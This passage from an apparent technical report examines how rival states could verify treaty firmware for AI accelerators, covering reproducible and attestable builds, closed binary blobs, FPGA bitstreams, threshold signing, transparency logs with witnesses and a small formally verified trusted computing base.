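Bootstrapping produces a compiler without relying on an existing one. The parties begin with a program so small that people can check every byte by hand, and use it to build a slightly more capable one. After many such steps, they have a modern compiler. In 2023 GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, completed such a chain starting from a 357-byte program.

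Someone still has to review the source at every step. Reproducible Builds (2025) relays a complaint that the chain through GNU Mes, a small compiler made for bootstrapping, depends on "ancient" software, including GCC 2.95.3 from 2001. Bootstrapping also assumes that the processor and the operating system's kernel run the seed correctly. If the kernel altered files as the compiler wrote them, the resulting binary could be compromised even if the seed were perfect.

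A bootstrapped compiler can serve as T in Wheeler's test. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which Reproducible Builds reported in February 2026, presents pnut, a C compiler that can start from readable source and any standard Unix shell (the program that interprets typed commands). Several independent shells exist, so rival states could each start from a different one.

### Attestable builds

Some developers would rather not make their builds deterministic, and some companies refuse to let rivals see their source. An attestable build, a method introduced by Hugenroth and colleagues, runs the compiler inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. *Attestable Audit* (2026) sets out the steps. The builder hashes the source and the build settings, compiles the program, measures the result, and obtains a signed report over

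H(hash of source, hash of settings, measurement of binary)

Whoever checks the report verifies the signature, confirms that an approved builder program was running, and compares the hashes. *Kettle* (2026), which presents another such system, explains that these checks replace repeating the build. The source can remain private, which might appeal to a chip maker with closed firmware, but approvers would still have to inspect the source that matches the reported hash under supervision.

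The reliability of this evidence depends on the hardware. *They don't care about this* (2026) lists what users of such environments must trust: the processor, its security firmware and the isolated program. Verifiers may also rely on an attestation service that the hardware maker runs. A maker that misused its keys could issue a valid report linking clean source to a malicious binary. Companies that already trust the same supplier can accept this risk, but states that relied on the maker in this way would restore the single trusted party that joint signing was supposed to remove. Such a failure doesn't require the maker's cooperation, as shown by the flaw in AMD's microcode check that threatened its confidential-computing feature.

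Using processors from two rival blocs would not solve this on its own. If the build were not reproducible, each processor would produce a different binary with its own report, and neither binary would have reports from both. To combine the reports, the parties would need the bit-for-bit equality that attestable builds were meant to make unnecessary. The builder program raises the same problem, since users have to know what it does. Kettle's developers therefore make each release of their own software reproducible.

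*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a way to avoid trusting the hardware maker. The compiler runs inside a virtual machine that outputs a cryptographic proof along with the binary. Anyone can use the proof to check that the named compiler produced that binary from the named source, without recompiling it. An infected compiler would still yield a valid proof, so the parties would also need Wheeler's test or a bootstrapped compiler.

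### Identical copies of a flawed program

None of these methods checks what the source code does. Levsen notes that insecure software remains insecure when it is built reproducibly. If the instruction to skip every second operation is in the source, and reviewers mistake it for an ordinary optimisation, five rival states can compile it on five clean computers, get the same hash and sign it in good faith. Only careful review of the source can prevent this, and review becomes harder as the code gets longer.

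## Why chip and device firmware is hard to rebuild exactly

Most Debian and Nix packages that match when rebuilt come from public source code. A firmware image usually contains parts that outsiders cannot compile, such as a chip maker's closed-source programs, a signature, or a secret unique to one device. Designers can avoid some of these problems by arranging the image differently, but others remain unless a company publishes code that it now keeps secret.

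### Closed binaries inside open firmware

A modern server processor has to run its maker's start-up code before it can run anyone else's. Makers often supply this code as a binary blob, which Libreboot's *Binary Blob Reduction Policy* defines as an executable that comes without source code people could reasonably study and modify.

The firmware company 3mdeb develops Dasharo, which builds on coreboot, an open-source replacement for the start-up firmware in PCs and servers. 3mdeb's *Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Dasharo v0.9.0 Released* (2026) breaks down the image for a server board with AMD processors. The image has 80% less closed code than Gigabyte's own firmware, but 4.95 MiB remains, compared with 1.57 MiB of open code, so only 24% of the code is open. Most of the closed code belongs to AMD's Platform Security Processor. The main processor will not start without this code, and AMD does not publish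 its source.

3mdeb's *Porting Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 server board with AMD Turin CPU to coreboot* (2025) describes how the build process inserts AMD's public binaries into the image. Everyone copies the same files, so two complete images could match bit for bit even though nobody has rebuilt three quarters of the code. A reader raised the same objection when LWN's *Debian bookworm live images now fully reproducible* (2025) reported the Debian developers' success, replying that no image containing non-free packages could be fully reproducible. The reader's stricter standard is the useful one for a treaty, because a copied file could contain an instruction to skip half the operations.

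Approvers can at least record the hash of every blob, so that nobody can swap one unnoticed. According to Dasharo (2026), the AMD release includes a list of its components, including the security processor's binaries. Such a list identifies the version of each binary but doesn't show what the binary does.

Other blobs have no licence that allows redistribution, so Dasharo provides scripts that extract them from a backup of the machine's existing firmware and insert them into the new image. Five approvers would then have to show that they had all extracted the same file. Checking an installed copy can also be difficult. On the laptops that 3mdeb adapted to Intel's Boot Guard, the main processor cannot read the area of memory that holds the firmware of Intel's Management Engine, another built-in processor, so an inspector would need separate equipment to read the memory chip directly.

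### Separating the signature from the image

An outsider without the signing key cannot reproduce a signature. If the signature is inside the image, an otherwise identical rebuild will have a different hash from the official file.

The solution is to compare only the part the signature covers. In this example, an image has nine digits, and the toy hash is again the remainder when n² is divided by 997.

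| Digits | Contents | Official release | Outsider's rebuild | Tampered release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Version and device type | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 4–6 | Program | 773 | 773 | 776 |
| 7–9 | Signature | 519 | 000 | 290 |
| | Hash of all nine digits | 931 | 903 | 920 |
| | Hash of digits 1–6 | 765 | 765 | 305 |

The hashes of the files' first six digits can distinguish an honest release from a tampered one, unlike the hashes of the whole files, which all differ. The signer also has to hash only these six digits, because a signature cannot cover itself.

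Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* applies this method to a laptop. The official image and a home-built one had different SHA-256 hashes, but the comparison tool romscope found differences in only two regions, VBLOCK_A and GBB. It reported that the files matched and had probably been signed with different keys.

Treaty approvers should not ignore either region entirely. The GBB region holds public keys that the start-up code trusts, so a malicious signer could secretly change a key there. Approvers would need to check those keys against an agreed list. Unused space is another risk. On the ODROID H4+, a small computer whose image layout Dasharo publishes, the VBLOCK_A region takes up 64 KiB, far more than a signature needs. Approvers should confirm that the rest of such a region is blank.

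Keeping signatures outside the image is simpler. Petrie and Aarne's Algorithm 1 takes the firmware and the signatures as separate inputs. Dasharo publishes the image, its hash, and the signature on that hash as separate files. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's update file starts with a section for keys and signatures, followed separately by the firmware images.

A wrapper can achieve the same result when an existing format has no room for a good signature. 3mdeb's *Better UEFI Update Capsules for Open Source firmware* describes placing a complete update file inside a second one used only for authentication. Removing the outer file leaves the inner one intact for comparison. The outer signature also fixes the number and order of the programs inside, which the original format could not do. Open firmware can still have weak update security. The AMD server release, for example, still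 uses the older format and does not enforce signature checks on these update files.

Tools that remove a signature can introduce new differences. Unredacted's *feat(repro): content-addressed .deb hashing; per-package verdict* (July 2026) corrected a script that removed signatures by unpacking a software package and compressing it again. The compression differed between Linux distributions, so the hash did too. Masking the signature bytes in place avoids this problem.

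Dasharo also lets outsiders match the whole file. It publishes a second copy of each release, signed with the developer key that its build system uses, so an outsider's correct build should match that copy completely.

Some firmware images contain information about their owner or the individual machine. Heads, an open-source firmware project, lets owners insert their own public key into a finished image. Approvers can build and compare the image before anyone adds this data, but the copy on each machine will still have a different hash. A treaty device would do better to keep its secrets in fuses, as Caliptra does, so that every device of one type can store the same firmware.

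### Encrypted firmware

Makers may encrypt firmware to protect trade secrets, and a treaty device might use encryption to deter tampering. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure whose electrical properties generate a secret key. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, so the device can no longer decrypt the firmware its accelerator needs. Each enclosure has its own key, so two devices with identical firmware would store different encrypted files.

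Approvers can avoid that problem by building, hashing and signing the firmware before anyone encrypts it. The device must measure the firmware after decrypting it, or its attestation will contain a hash that nobody else can calculate.

But publishing the source would defeat this kind of lock. Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers would need to obtain the accelerator's firmware only once to unlock all their devices, and that a single employee could leak it. If the source were public, attackers could build the firmware themselves. Petrie and Aarne also suggest encrypting the accelerator's tuning values. The parties could do that instead and leave the firmware readable.

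Encryption can also hide the settings that a factory writes into a chip. According to Microchip's *Generating Root CA Certificate Hash*, a Microchip tool uses secret keys associated with the chip's ROM code to encrypt the hash of the certificate that a device will trust. An inspector with only the encrypted file could not tell whose certificate it was. Approvers would have to watch this step at the factory or read the setting back from the finished device.

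### Licensed compilers and old toolchains

Free compilers such as GCC support most processors, but chip design often depends on proprietary tools. OpenTitan's source is public, but its *FPGA Reference Manual* refers developers to Vivado, AMD's licensed design software, for building the version that runs on a programmable chip. Developers without a licence can run some tests in a simulator.

Each approver could buy its own copy of a closed compiler, but the supplier or the supplier's government might later refuse to renew the licence. The approvers also could not use Wheeler's test on the compiler, because the test requires its source code.

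A treaty may also last longer than the tools used to build its firmware. The Swedish company Tillitis publishes the source code for the TKey, a small USB security device it makes. The company's *Release Notes* give the hash that a clean build should produce and name a container (a packaged set of build tools) that produces it. Three releases in 2023 and 2024 each used a different container version, so checking all three requires all three versions.

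A build script from Tillitis (2025) identifies one tool by an exact revision because the tool had no numbered releases. The script works only while someone still stores that revision. Complete virtual machines preserve more of the build environment, but one drawback Dasharo lists is that old images may not work with later virtualisation software. The parties to a treaty could archive the tools' source code together with the containers and an emulator for the original computer. If they rebuilt every supported release once a year, they would discover a missing component before they urgently needed it.

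Developers who keep an old compiler also keep its faults. Tillitis once found that its compiler, while optimising the program, had deleted an instruction to wipe memory. Everyone who used that compiler could have reproduced the same binary, which lacked the wipe that reviewers saw in the source.

Switching to a newer compiler creates extra work because it can change instructions throughout the program. Even a tiny source change can affect other parts of the image. When Dasharo's developers compared two images whose sources differed only in the version number, they found altered memory offsets and relocated blocks of code. Approvers might therefore change the compiler in one update and the program in another, so they can investigate each set of differences separately.

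### Code in read-only memory

Outsiders may be able to rebuild the ROM program exactly, but neither they nor the manufacturer can replace it in a finished chip. In April 2026, *Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py* (swenson, 2026) added tables that list the source revision and hashes of every official Caliptra ROM and firmware release. One ROM release had no published binary, so its tool can build that ROM from source. Because the ROM contains the identifier of its source revision, a rebuilder must use that same revision to get a matching file.

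Each Caliptra ROM also contains a hash of itself. The tool recalculates this hash from the published file, but it cannot examine the ROM inside a particular chip. A malicious chip could run different code and still report the genuine hash. To get independent proof, a verifier would have to read the ROM electrically or with a microscope.

Mistakes in the ROM are permanent, so reviewers need to find them before manufacture. NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days assessing Caliptra's ROM and firmware. When its consultants later checked the fixes, they found another problem, which the developers also corrected.

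Arm's Runtime Security Engine, a security subsystem for chips, lets the manufacturer choose part of the start-up code after making the silicon. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE ROM Release 2024-04-08* (2024) explains that the engine's ROM can load a second program from one-time-programmable memory and check it against a stored hash. The manufacturer cannot correct this program after writing it to that memory.

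Devices made in different years may contain different permanent code (ROM). CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists version 1.1 firmware as compatible with ROM versions 1.0 and 1.1. Whoever approves a firmware update for treaty hardware would have to test it with every ROM version still in service.

### FPGAs

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits customers can rearrange after manufacture. A configuration file called a bitstream sets the chip's many small lookup tables and switchable wires. If a guarantee processor used an FPGA, approvers would have to rebuild the bitstream as well as the processor's programs.

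Engineers describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog. Software then converts that source into a bitstream in four steps:

1. Synthesis turns the description into a list of lookup tables and the connections between them.
2. Placement gives each table a position on the chip.
3. Routing chooses the wires that connect them.
4. Bitstream generation writes all these choices into a file.

Many different bitstreams can describe the same circuit. For instance, a lookup table with two inputs stores four bits, one for each combination of inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11). For the function "A and not B", the table contains 0010 if A uses the first input and 0100 if B does, so the bitstreams differ even though the circuit behaves the same way.

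Placement causes much more variation. There are 1,000! ways to arrange 1,000 different tables in 1,000 positions, a number with 2,568 digits. Placement tools cannot try them all, so they commonly use random choices to search for a good arrangement. Different random seeds lead to different arrangements, some of which are too slow for the chip's clock. Tillitis includes a script that searches for a seed whose arrangement is fast enough.

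If developers publish the seed and the exact tool versions, others can repeat the search and get the same result. This is possible for the TKey because it uses open tools, namely Yosys for synthesis, nextpnr for placement and routing, and IceStorm for the bitstream. The TKey's published hash covers the whole bitstream, with a placeholder in place of the device's secret. The factory can patch the real secret into the finished file without repeating the build.

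The bitstream in a finished TKey is harder to check. Tillitis' tools can lock the configuration memory so that nobody can read it from outside. This lock protects the secret but also prevents an inspector from comparing the stored bitstream with a rebuild.

A guarantee processor might also need to be much larger than the TKey. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. An FPGA large enough to do this might depend on its manufacturer's closed tools, as OpenTitan's FPGA version does.

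Petrie and Aarne nevertheless favour FPGAs as one way to make the guarantee processor easier to audit. Anyone can inspect a published configuration, and the chip's repetitive structure might make physical alterations easier to spot. Owners can also load different layouts of the same circuit, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the chip would hold the operation counter. This would make many kinds of hidden circuit impractical.

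The parties could vary the layout and still keep builds reproducible. After the factory had made the chips, the parties could jointly draw 100 random seeds and publish them. Each approver would build a bitstream from every seed, and the verifier would accept any of the resulting hashes. Every update would require 100 builds, and some seeds might produce layouts that don't meet the required speed.

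The people who sign updates for an FPGA also have more power, because a malicious update can change the circuit that does the checking or counting. An update to an ordinary chip can only replace its programs.

### What people can rebuild today

| Project | What people can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| coreboot | All 151 images in a November 2026 test matched | The test left out the programs that coreboot starts |
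| Dasharo on a NovaCustom laptop | A rebuild matched apart from signatures and keys | Binaries from Intel |
| Dasharo on an AMD server | The open 24% of the code | Binaries from AMD |
| Talos server firmware | Several components, in code from about 2018 | At least one component did not match |
| OpenBMC | Its build system includes reproducibility tests | Code that server makers add |
| OpenTitan | Public source for the ROM and later stages | A licensed tool for some FPGA builds |
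| Caliptra | Source revisions and hashes for official releases | No list of independent rebuilds |
| TKey | A published hash for the whole FPGA bitstream | The finished device may be unreadable |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Measurements against NVIDIA's own values | Most firmware source is closed |

Coreboot has the clearest outside evidence of reproducibility because a separate project, Reproducible Builds, tests it. *Reproducible Coreboot* compiles each image twice, changing settings such as the time zone and language but keeping the same tools and type of processor. Both builds leave out the payload, the program that coreboot starts next. Payloads make up nearly four fifths of the open code in the ODROID H4+ image, so even if every coreboot build matched, the test would cover only a small part of what that computer runs.

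Raptor Computing Systems' *Firmware/Reproducible Builds/Status* reports results for each part of its Talos servers. The on-chip controller's firmware was reproducible, another component needed a patch, and the Hostboot Data component was not reproducible. A list like this is more useful to an approver than one percentage for the whole machine because it shows where an attacker could hide a change.

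OpenBMC is open-source firmware for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Its developers build it with Yocto, a toolkit for making custom Linux systems. The Yocto Project's *Reproducible Builds* explains that server makers can run Yocto's reproducibility test on their own additions, but can also exclude packages from it. An approver would therefore need an exact list of the packages tested to assess any claim that a BMC image had passed.

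GPU firmware is the hardest for outsiders to rebuild. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the GPU. Programs written for an open instruction set can still be closed. NVIDIA began publishing the source of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but outsiders still cannot rebuild most of the firmware that runs on the GPU itself.

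The flexHEG interlock could make these closed programs less important, so the parties might need to rebuild only the guarantee processor's firmware. But one of Petrie and Aarne's options for counting operations is to read the accelerator's own performance counters, and closed GPU firmware could falsify those readings.

### Silicon that may not match its design

Matching firmware shows what instructions the chip receives, but not how its circuits carry them out. A factory could alter a processor to run the approved program correctly except when increasing the operation counter. The firmware's source, binary and hash would all still be genuine.

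Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. A detailed scan usually involves stripping away a chip's layers, which destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of a large batch is altered and inspectors scan n chips, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

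If 1% of the chips are altered, scanning 300 gives a 95% chance of detection. If only 0.1% are altered, inspectors have to scan, and so destroy, about 3,000 chips for the same chance. These figures assume that the sample is random and that a scan always reveals an alteration, although it might miss a subtle one.

Sampling works best against a state that needs many altered chips to evade a limit on computing. It would probably miss ten chips altered for spying or sabotage in a batch of a million. Inspectors also have to prevent anyone from swapping chips after sampling, so the approved batch needs seals and records until it reaches the data centre.

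## Public logs that expose a secret second version

Approvers who have all rebuilt the same sound binary can still secretly sign a different one. Suppose a treaty requires signatures from four of five states. Four of them publish firmware with an accurate operation counter, then secretly sign a version whose counter skips every second operation and install it in one data centre. Devices accept either version because both carry four genuine signatures. Inspectors who examine devices elsewhere find only the published one. Sigsum, a project that designs public logs of signatures, cites the FBI's request to Apple in the San Bernardino case as a real attempt to obtain signed software for selected users.

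Aarne and Petrie describe a variant that needs fewer conspirators. In their basic design, every approver must sign new firmware, but a smaller number can extend the current version before it expires. If all the approvers agreed on stricter firmware after new evidence of danger, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. The devices there could not detect that stricter firmware existed, and rollback protection would not help because they had never installed the newer version.

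### How far two groups of signers overlap

If k of n parties sign one version and k sign a conflicting version, at least 2k − n parties must have signed both, because only n parties supplied the 2k signatures. If honest signers never sign conflicting versions, this can happen only when at least 2k − n signers are dishonest.

With n = 5 and k = 4, at least three signers must sign both versions. For example, A, B, C and D might sign the public version while A, B, C and E sign the secret one. If only A and B were dishonest, each version would still need two honest signatures. That requires four honest signers, since each signs only one version, but only three remain.

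A 3-of-5 rule is much weaker because two groups of three signers can overlap in only one member. Signer C could sign two versions, showing one to A and B and the other to D and E, and all four might sign in good faith.

| Signatures required | Dishonest signers needed for a conflict | Refusals that block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

When an update needs k signatures from n approvers and an extension needs m, at least k + m − n approvers must sign both. If all five approvers must sign updates, this overlap equals m, so one dishonest approver is enough if a single signature can extend old firmware, and three are needed if extensions require a majority. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring a larger share of approvers for extensions, but this makes it easier for a few of them to shut devices down by refusing to sign.

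Honest signers also need to know what counts as a conflict. Two different files with the same version number might be legitimate if one is for a power sensor and the other is for a guarantee processor, while an extension can conflict with a newer version that has a different number. Each signer would have to record the device types, versions and dates it had approved, and check every new request against that record.

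### Hash trees

If enough signers are dishonest, the parties can still try to expose the secret version with a transparency log, an append-only public record in which every released firmware version must appear. If devices reject firmware without proof of logging, conspirators have to publish a version's hash before they can install it, even if only one data centre's devices can run that version.

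Logs usually store their entries in a hash tree, so a device can check one entry without downloading the rest. In this example, the log contains four releases, 770, 771, 772 and 773. The toy hash of n is again the remainder when n² is divided by 997.

| Level | First half of the log | Second half of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each release | H(770) = 682, H(771) = 229 | H(772) = 775, H(773) = 326 |
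| Hash of each pair | H(682229) = 198 | H(775326) = 945 |
| Root of the tree | H(198945) = 646 | |

To prove that release 773 is in the log, the log's operator supplies two hashes, 775 and 198. The device hashes the release to get 326, joins this to 775 and hashes again to get 945, then joins 198 to 945 and hashes once more to get the root, 646. If the device had received the altered program 776, the same steps would have given 985, 067 and finally 235, which does not match the root.

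This inclusion proof needs about log₂(N) hashes for a log of N entries. An archived log of Google's Android apps has 1,797,152 entries, so a proof takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. When the example log contained only its first two releases, its root was 198. Anyone who kept that number can ask for the hash of the newer half, 945, and confirm that H(198945) is 646, the new root. If the operator had changed or deleted either of those releases, this check would fail. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) explains how such proofs let users check a log whose operator they do not trust.

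### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, which is called a split view. The operator would show inspectors the tree with root 646 and send a chosen data centre proofs from a second tree, with root 235, in which 776 replaces 773. Both trees begin with the same two releases, so someone who remembers only 198 would accept either.

Witnesses are independent parties that remember the last root they signed and sign a new one only after checking a consistency proof. A witness that had signed 646 for the four-entry log would refuse to sign 235. One honest witness is enough to check that a log is append-only, according to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, but it takes several witnesses to show that everyone sees the same log. Users can therefore require signatures from a set number of witnesses.

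The overlap rule applies to witnesses too. If devices and inspectors both require signatures from five of seven witnesses, at least three witnesses must be dishonest to create a split view. Three witnesses could also block every update by refusing to sign, which gives rival states that run witnesses another way to obstruct. They would have less excuse to refuse, because witnesses check only the tree and do not endorse the firmware.

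In an early version of Sigsum's design, witnesses poll the log at least once a minute and sign only roots less than five minutes old. Getting a signed root takes up to ten minutes, which is tolerable even for an urgent firmware fix.

### What a device should check before installing

A treaty device could accept an update only after it had:

1. counted k valid signatures from approvers
2. hashed the file and used the inclusion proof to calculate the log's root
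3. found the log's signature on that root, with signatures from enough witnesses whose public keys it already held
4. checked that the new root was consistent with the last one it had accepted.

Sigsum users are meant to make checks equivalent to the first three. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* recommends that users also keep old roots and check consistency themselves, which would give the device some protection if witnesses failed.

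The device should apply the same rules to lifetime extensions, parameter changes, and new lists of approvers or witnesses. Otherwise, the dishonest approver Aarne and Petrie describe could extend the old firmware's lifetime without leaving a public record.

None of these checks requires an internet connection. In Sigsum, the signer collects the proof from the log and sends it with the file. A courier could carry the firmware, approvals and proofs on one drive to an air-gapped device, which has no outside connection. An inclusion proof for a log of two million entries, with signatures from the log and five witnesses, takes about one kilobyte. Sigsum supports only Ed25519 signatures, and using quantum-resistant ML-DSA instead would raise the total to between 15 and 30 kilobytes.

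An air-gapped device can confirm that a version was in the log when the witnesses signed, but it can't detect whether a newer version has appeared since. If witnesses date their signatures and the device has a reliable clock, it can at least reject old proofs.

### Logs already in use

Several organisations already log software this way. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, has a public log called Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Client statistics*, Rekor received about 20 million entries a week in late 2025. Sigstore reports that the Python package index PyPI adopted its signed statements in November 2024, and that NVIDIA's software catalogue began using Sigstore to sign AI models in July 2025.

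| System | What the log covers | Date or scale | Who checks the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel phones | Factory images for Pixel 6 and later | First mentioned in 2021 | An owner who chooses to |
| Google's Android apps | Production apps released after 1 May 2026 | Nearly 1.8 million entries in the first log | Users and researchers |
| Rekor | Signatures on open-source software | About 20 million new entries a week | Users' software, often offline |
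| ArmoredWitness | The witness devices' own firmware | 15 devices | The device |
| Apple's AI servers | All production server software | Introduced in 2024 | The user's phone, tablet or computer |

The Pixel log addresses the theft of a signing key. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that publishing to the log is separate from signing, so a thief with only the key could not add an entry. But the phone does not enforce logging. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* tells owners to connect the phone to a networked computer and run the log check there. An earlier Android design, which Google documents in its source code, stored proof of logging with the firmware and the log's public key in the device, so the device could check the proof itself.

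ArmoredWitness is closer to what a treaty device would need. It is a small open-source computer that acts as a witness for other logs, and its operating system checks signatures and proofs of logging before running the witness program. The *Device Firmware Verification Tool* lets the device's custodian extract the installed firmware and repeat the checks. However, one team, TrustFabric, operates all 15 devices in the network. According to transparency.dev, more independent operators would strengthen it. A treaty would need witnesses controlled by rival states.

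Apple requires the software on its AI servers to be publicly logged before they receive sensitive data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the public log. In June 2026, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that Apple would extend the system to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple treats firmware there as part of the trusted computing base. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestations based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

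This is good evidence that logs and attestation can work together on AI hardware, but Apple still approves all the software. Apple also allows up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing it. Under a treaty, that would be long enough to complete the 74-day training run in the earlier example before anyone could examine the firmware. Approvers would need the binary before installation, along with the source and build tools to reproduce it.

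### Unread entries and missing devices

Logging a malicious version does not stop anyone from installing it. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) warns that logs lose much of their value when nobody monitors new entries. Trail of Bits, a security company, has been improving a tool that alerts software developers when someone signs a release in their name.

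Web certificates, which browsers use to confirm a server's identity, show what can go wrong. From February 2024 to August 2025, an issuer called Fina CA produced twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that outsiders alerted the company only around the start of September 2025, and that it had no evidence of misuse. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs itself, as admitting, "We failed three times." Its monitoring did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and its filters could not have picked out the important alerts from so many.

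A treaty log should be much easier to read. Monthly releases for five types of device would produce 60 entries a year, so every state could investigate each one. Sigsum's logs store the hash of a file but not the file, so the treaty would have to oblige signers to hand over the file behind any entry and treat a refusal as grounds for inspection.

Conspirators who control enough approvals and are ready to abandon the agreement openly could log a malicious version and install it minutes later. Devices could accept an update only after it has been in the log for several days, but this would also delay repairs.

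The log also doesn't record which devices run each version. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips attest to their current firmware, but note that an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Those chips might be in a secret data centre, still running the old version. If their firmware expired and every extension had to appear in the log, the other parties would at least learn that someone was extending the old version, though not where the chips were.

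Apple's expanded system keeps a separate append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware it uses. A similar register of treaty chips would make it harder to deny that a missing chip had existed, but finding the chip would take inspections or intelligence work.

### Signing devices that number every signature

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a way to prevent conflicting approvals. Each approver's private key would be kept inside its own guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or time to every signature and record what it had signed. For example, if A's processor had approved the new firmware as number 41, it would reject a later request from A to extend the old firmware for the same period.

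A simpler device might sign any request but number each signature. If the secret extension were number 42, A's next public approval would be 43. Inspectors would notice the gap only when 43 appeared. To find out sooner, they could request a signed report of the latest number from the device.

A signing device that refuses conflicting requests could prevent a second version from being signed, without relying on anyone to read a log. But each state would presumably keep its device in its own building and have years to try to extract the key. Anyone who succeeded could sign with any serial number. The parties would also have to ensure that nobody had copied the key beforehand and that a firmware update to the device could not remove its counter. Replacing a broken device would require a new key and a new count. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, whereas public logs already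 handle millions of signatures.

The two methods could cover some of each other's weaknesses. If the log published the serial numbers, every party could check them for gaps. A state that extracted its key might sign a secret extension with a number it had already used. But treaty devices would accept the extension only with proof that it had been logged, and logging it would leave two signatures with the same number in the log.

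## Making the trusted code small, open and formally verified

Five approvers can read the same source code, rebuild it on clean computers, log its hash and sign it, and still install firmware with a flaw none of them noticed. *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification* (Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in SUIT, an internet standard for updating small connected devices. SUIT protects an update all the way from its author to the device but doesn't guarantee that the content is safe.

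A flaw that everyone misses can be as small as storing a count in too few bits. An accelerator that performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second passes 2⁶⁴ operations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, after ten hours. If a programmer stored the count in 64 bits, a common size for large whole numbers, it would then restart from zero. In the earlier example of a 74-day run on 50,000 accelerators, the reported total could never exceed 9.2 × 10²³, although the true total was 1.6 × 10²⁶. The code would still pass any test shorter than ten hours. Petrie and Aarne suggest 12 bytes for each count, which would last five million years at that speed. A reviewer who found 8 bytes (64 bits) instead could not tell whether the programmer had made a mistake or planted the flaw.

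If the program is short, review is easier, and the approvers can also ask for a mathematical proof that it does what it should.

### Reducing the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and code that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Petrie and Aarne expect a dedicated guarantee processor to be much easier to audit than a whole accelerator, because it can be smaller, simpler and slower. They estimate that designing an open-source one would take 10 to 40 person-years. Its firmware can also stay small if the designers follow a few rules.

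**Update checking should be separate from the rule code.** The code that checks updates should rarely change, but the rules may change with every generation of AI models. If one program did both jobs, approvers would have to review the update check again after every rule change, and a flaw in the rule code might let an attacker overwrite the firmware.

No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, a limit Petrie and Aarne mention when discussing scanning AI workloads. Rules written as data, with only sums and comparisons and no loops, avoid this problem because evaluating them always finishes and people can read them line by line.

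Trusted code should avoid parsers, which work out the structure of incoming data, because attackers often target them with malformed files. Fixed layouts need hardly any parsing. In Petrie and Aarne's operation log, an entry for an accelerator needs a 16-byte identifier, a 12-byte count and one bit for its type. If every such entry takes exactly 29 bytes, entry 500 starts at byte 14,500, and the program doesn't have to rely on a length supplied by someone else. Supermicro's faulty update check, by contrast, relied on information inside the file it was checking.

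**Remove network code.** An ordinary computer can download each update and place it in a buffer for the guarantee processor to check.

A small kernel can isolate the remaining components from one another by controlling which parts of memory each may use and which other components it may contact. A flaw in one component then can't easily affect the rest.

The table is an example inventory for a guarantee processor built this way, whose claims are all yes-or-no answers. "Yes" in the table means a flaw in the component could make the statement at the top of the column false.

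| Component | Only approved firmware runs | Claims about operations are true | The device blocks forbidden workloads | The prover's data stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption between accelerators | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operation counter | No | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
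| Rule evaluator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Report writer, which holds the attestation key | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network and storage drivers | No | No | No | No |

Every claim depends on the update checker, because a malicious update that got past it could replace all the other components. The operation counter handles the prover's data, but the kernel lets it pass on only a count. Reports give only a yes-or-no answer based on that count, so a malicious counter could leak about one bit per answer. If reports contained the exact count, the counter could hide much more data in the last few digits.

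A faulty driver can delay or drop messages but cannot forge them, because it has no keys. However, many network cards can write directly to a computer's memory, so the hardware has to restrict that access or the drivers become part of the trusted computing base again.

Some convenient features would make the trusted code harder to verify. Petrie and Aarne warn that adapting an existing AI framework such as PyTorch could introduce vulnerabilities, because it was not designed for security. They also suggest running a language model on the device to search usage logs for disguised workloads. Such a model could help flag suspicious activity, but reviewers cannot check its billions of parameters, so a treaty limit should not depend on it alone.

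### Proving one property of the update checker

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. For the update checker, the most important property to prove is that the device installs an image only if at least k distinct approvers signed it and its version number is higher than that of the installed image.

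Let A be the list of approvers, S the signatures that arrive with image m, and v the installed version. The specification is then:

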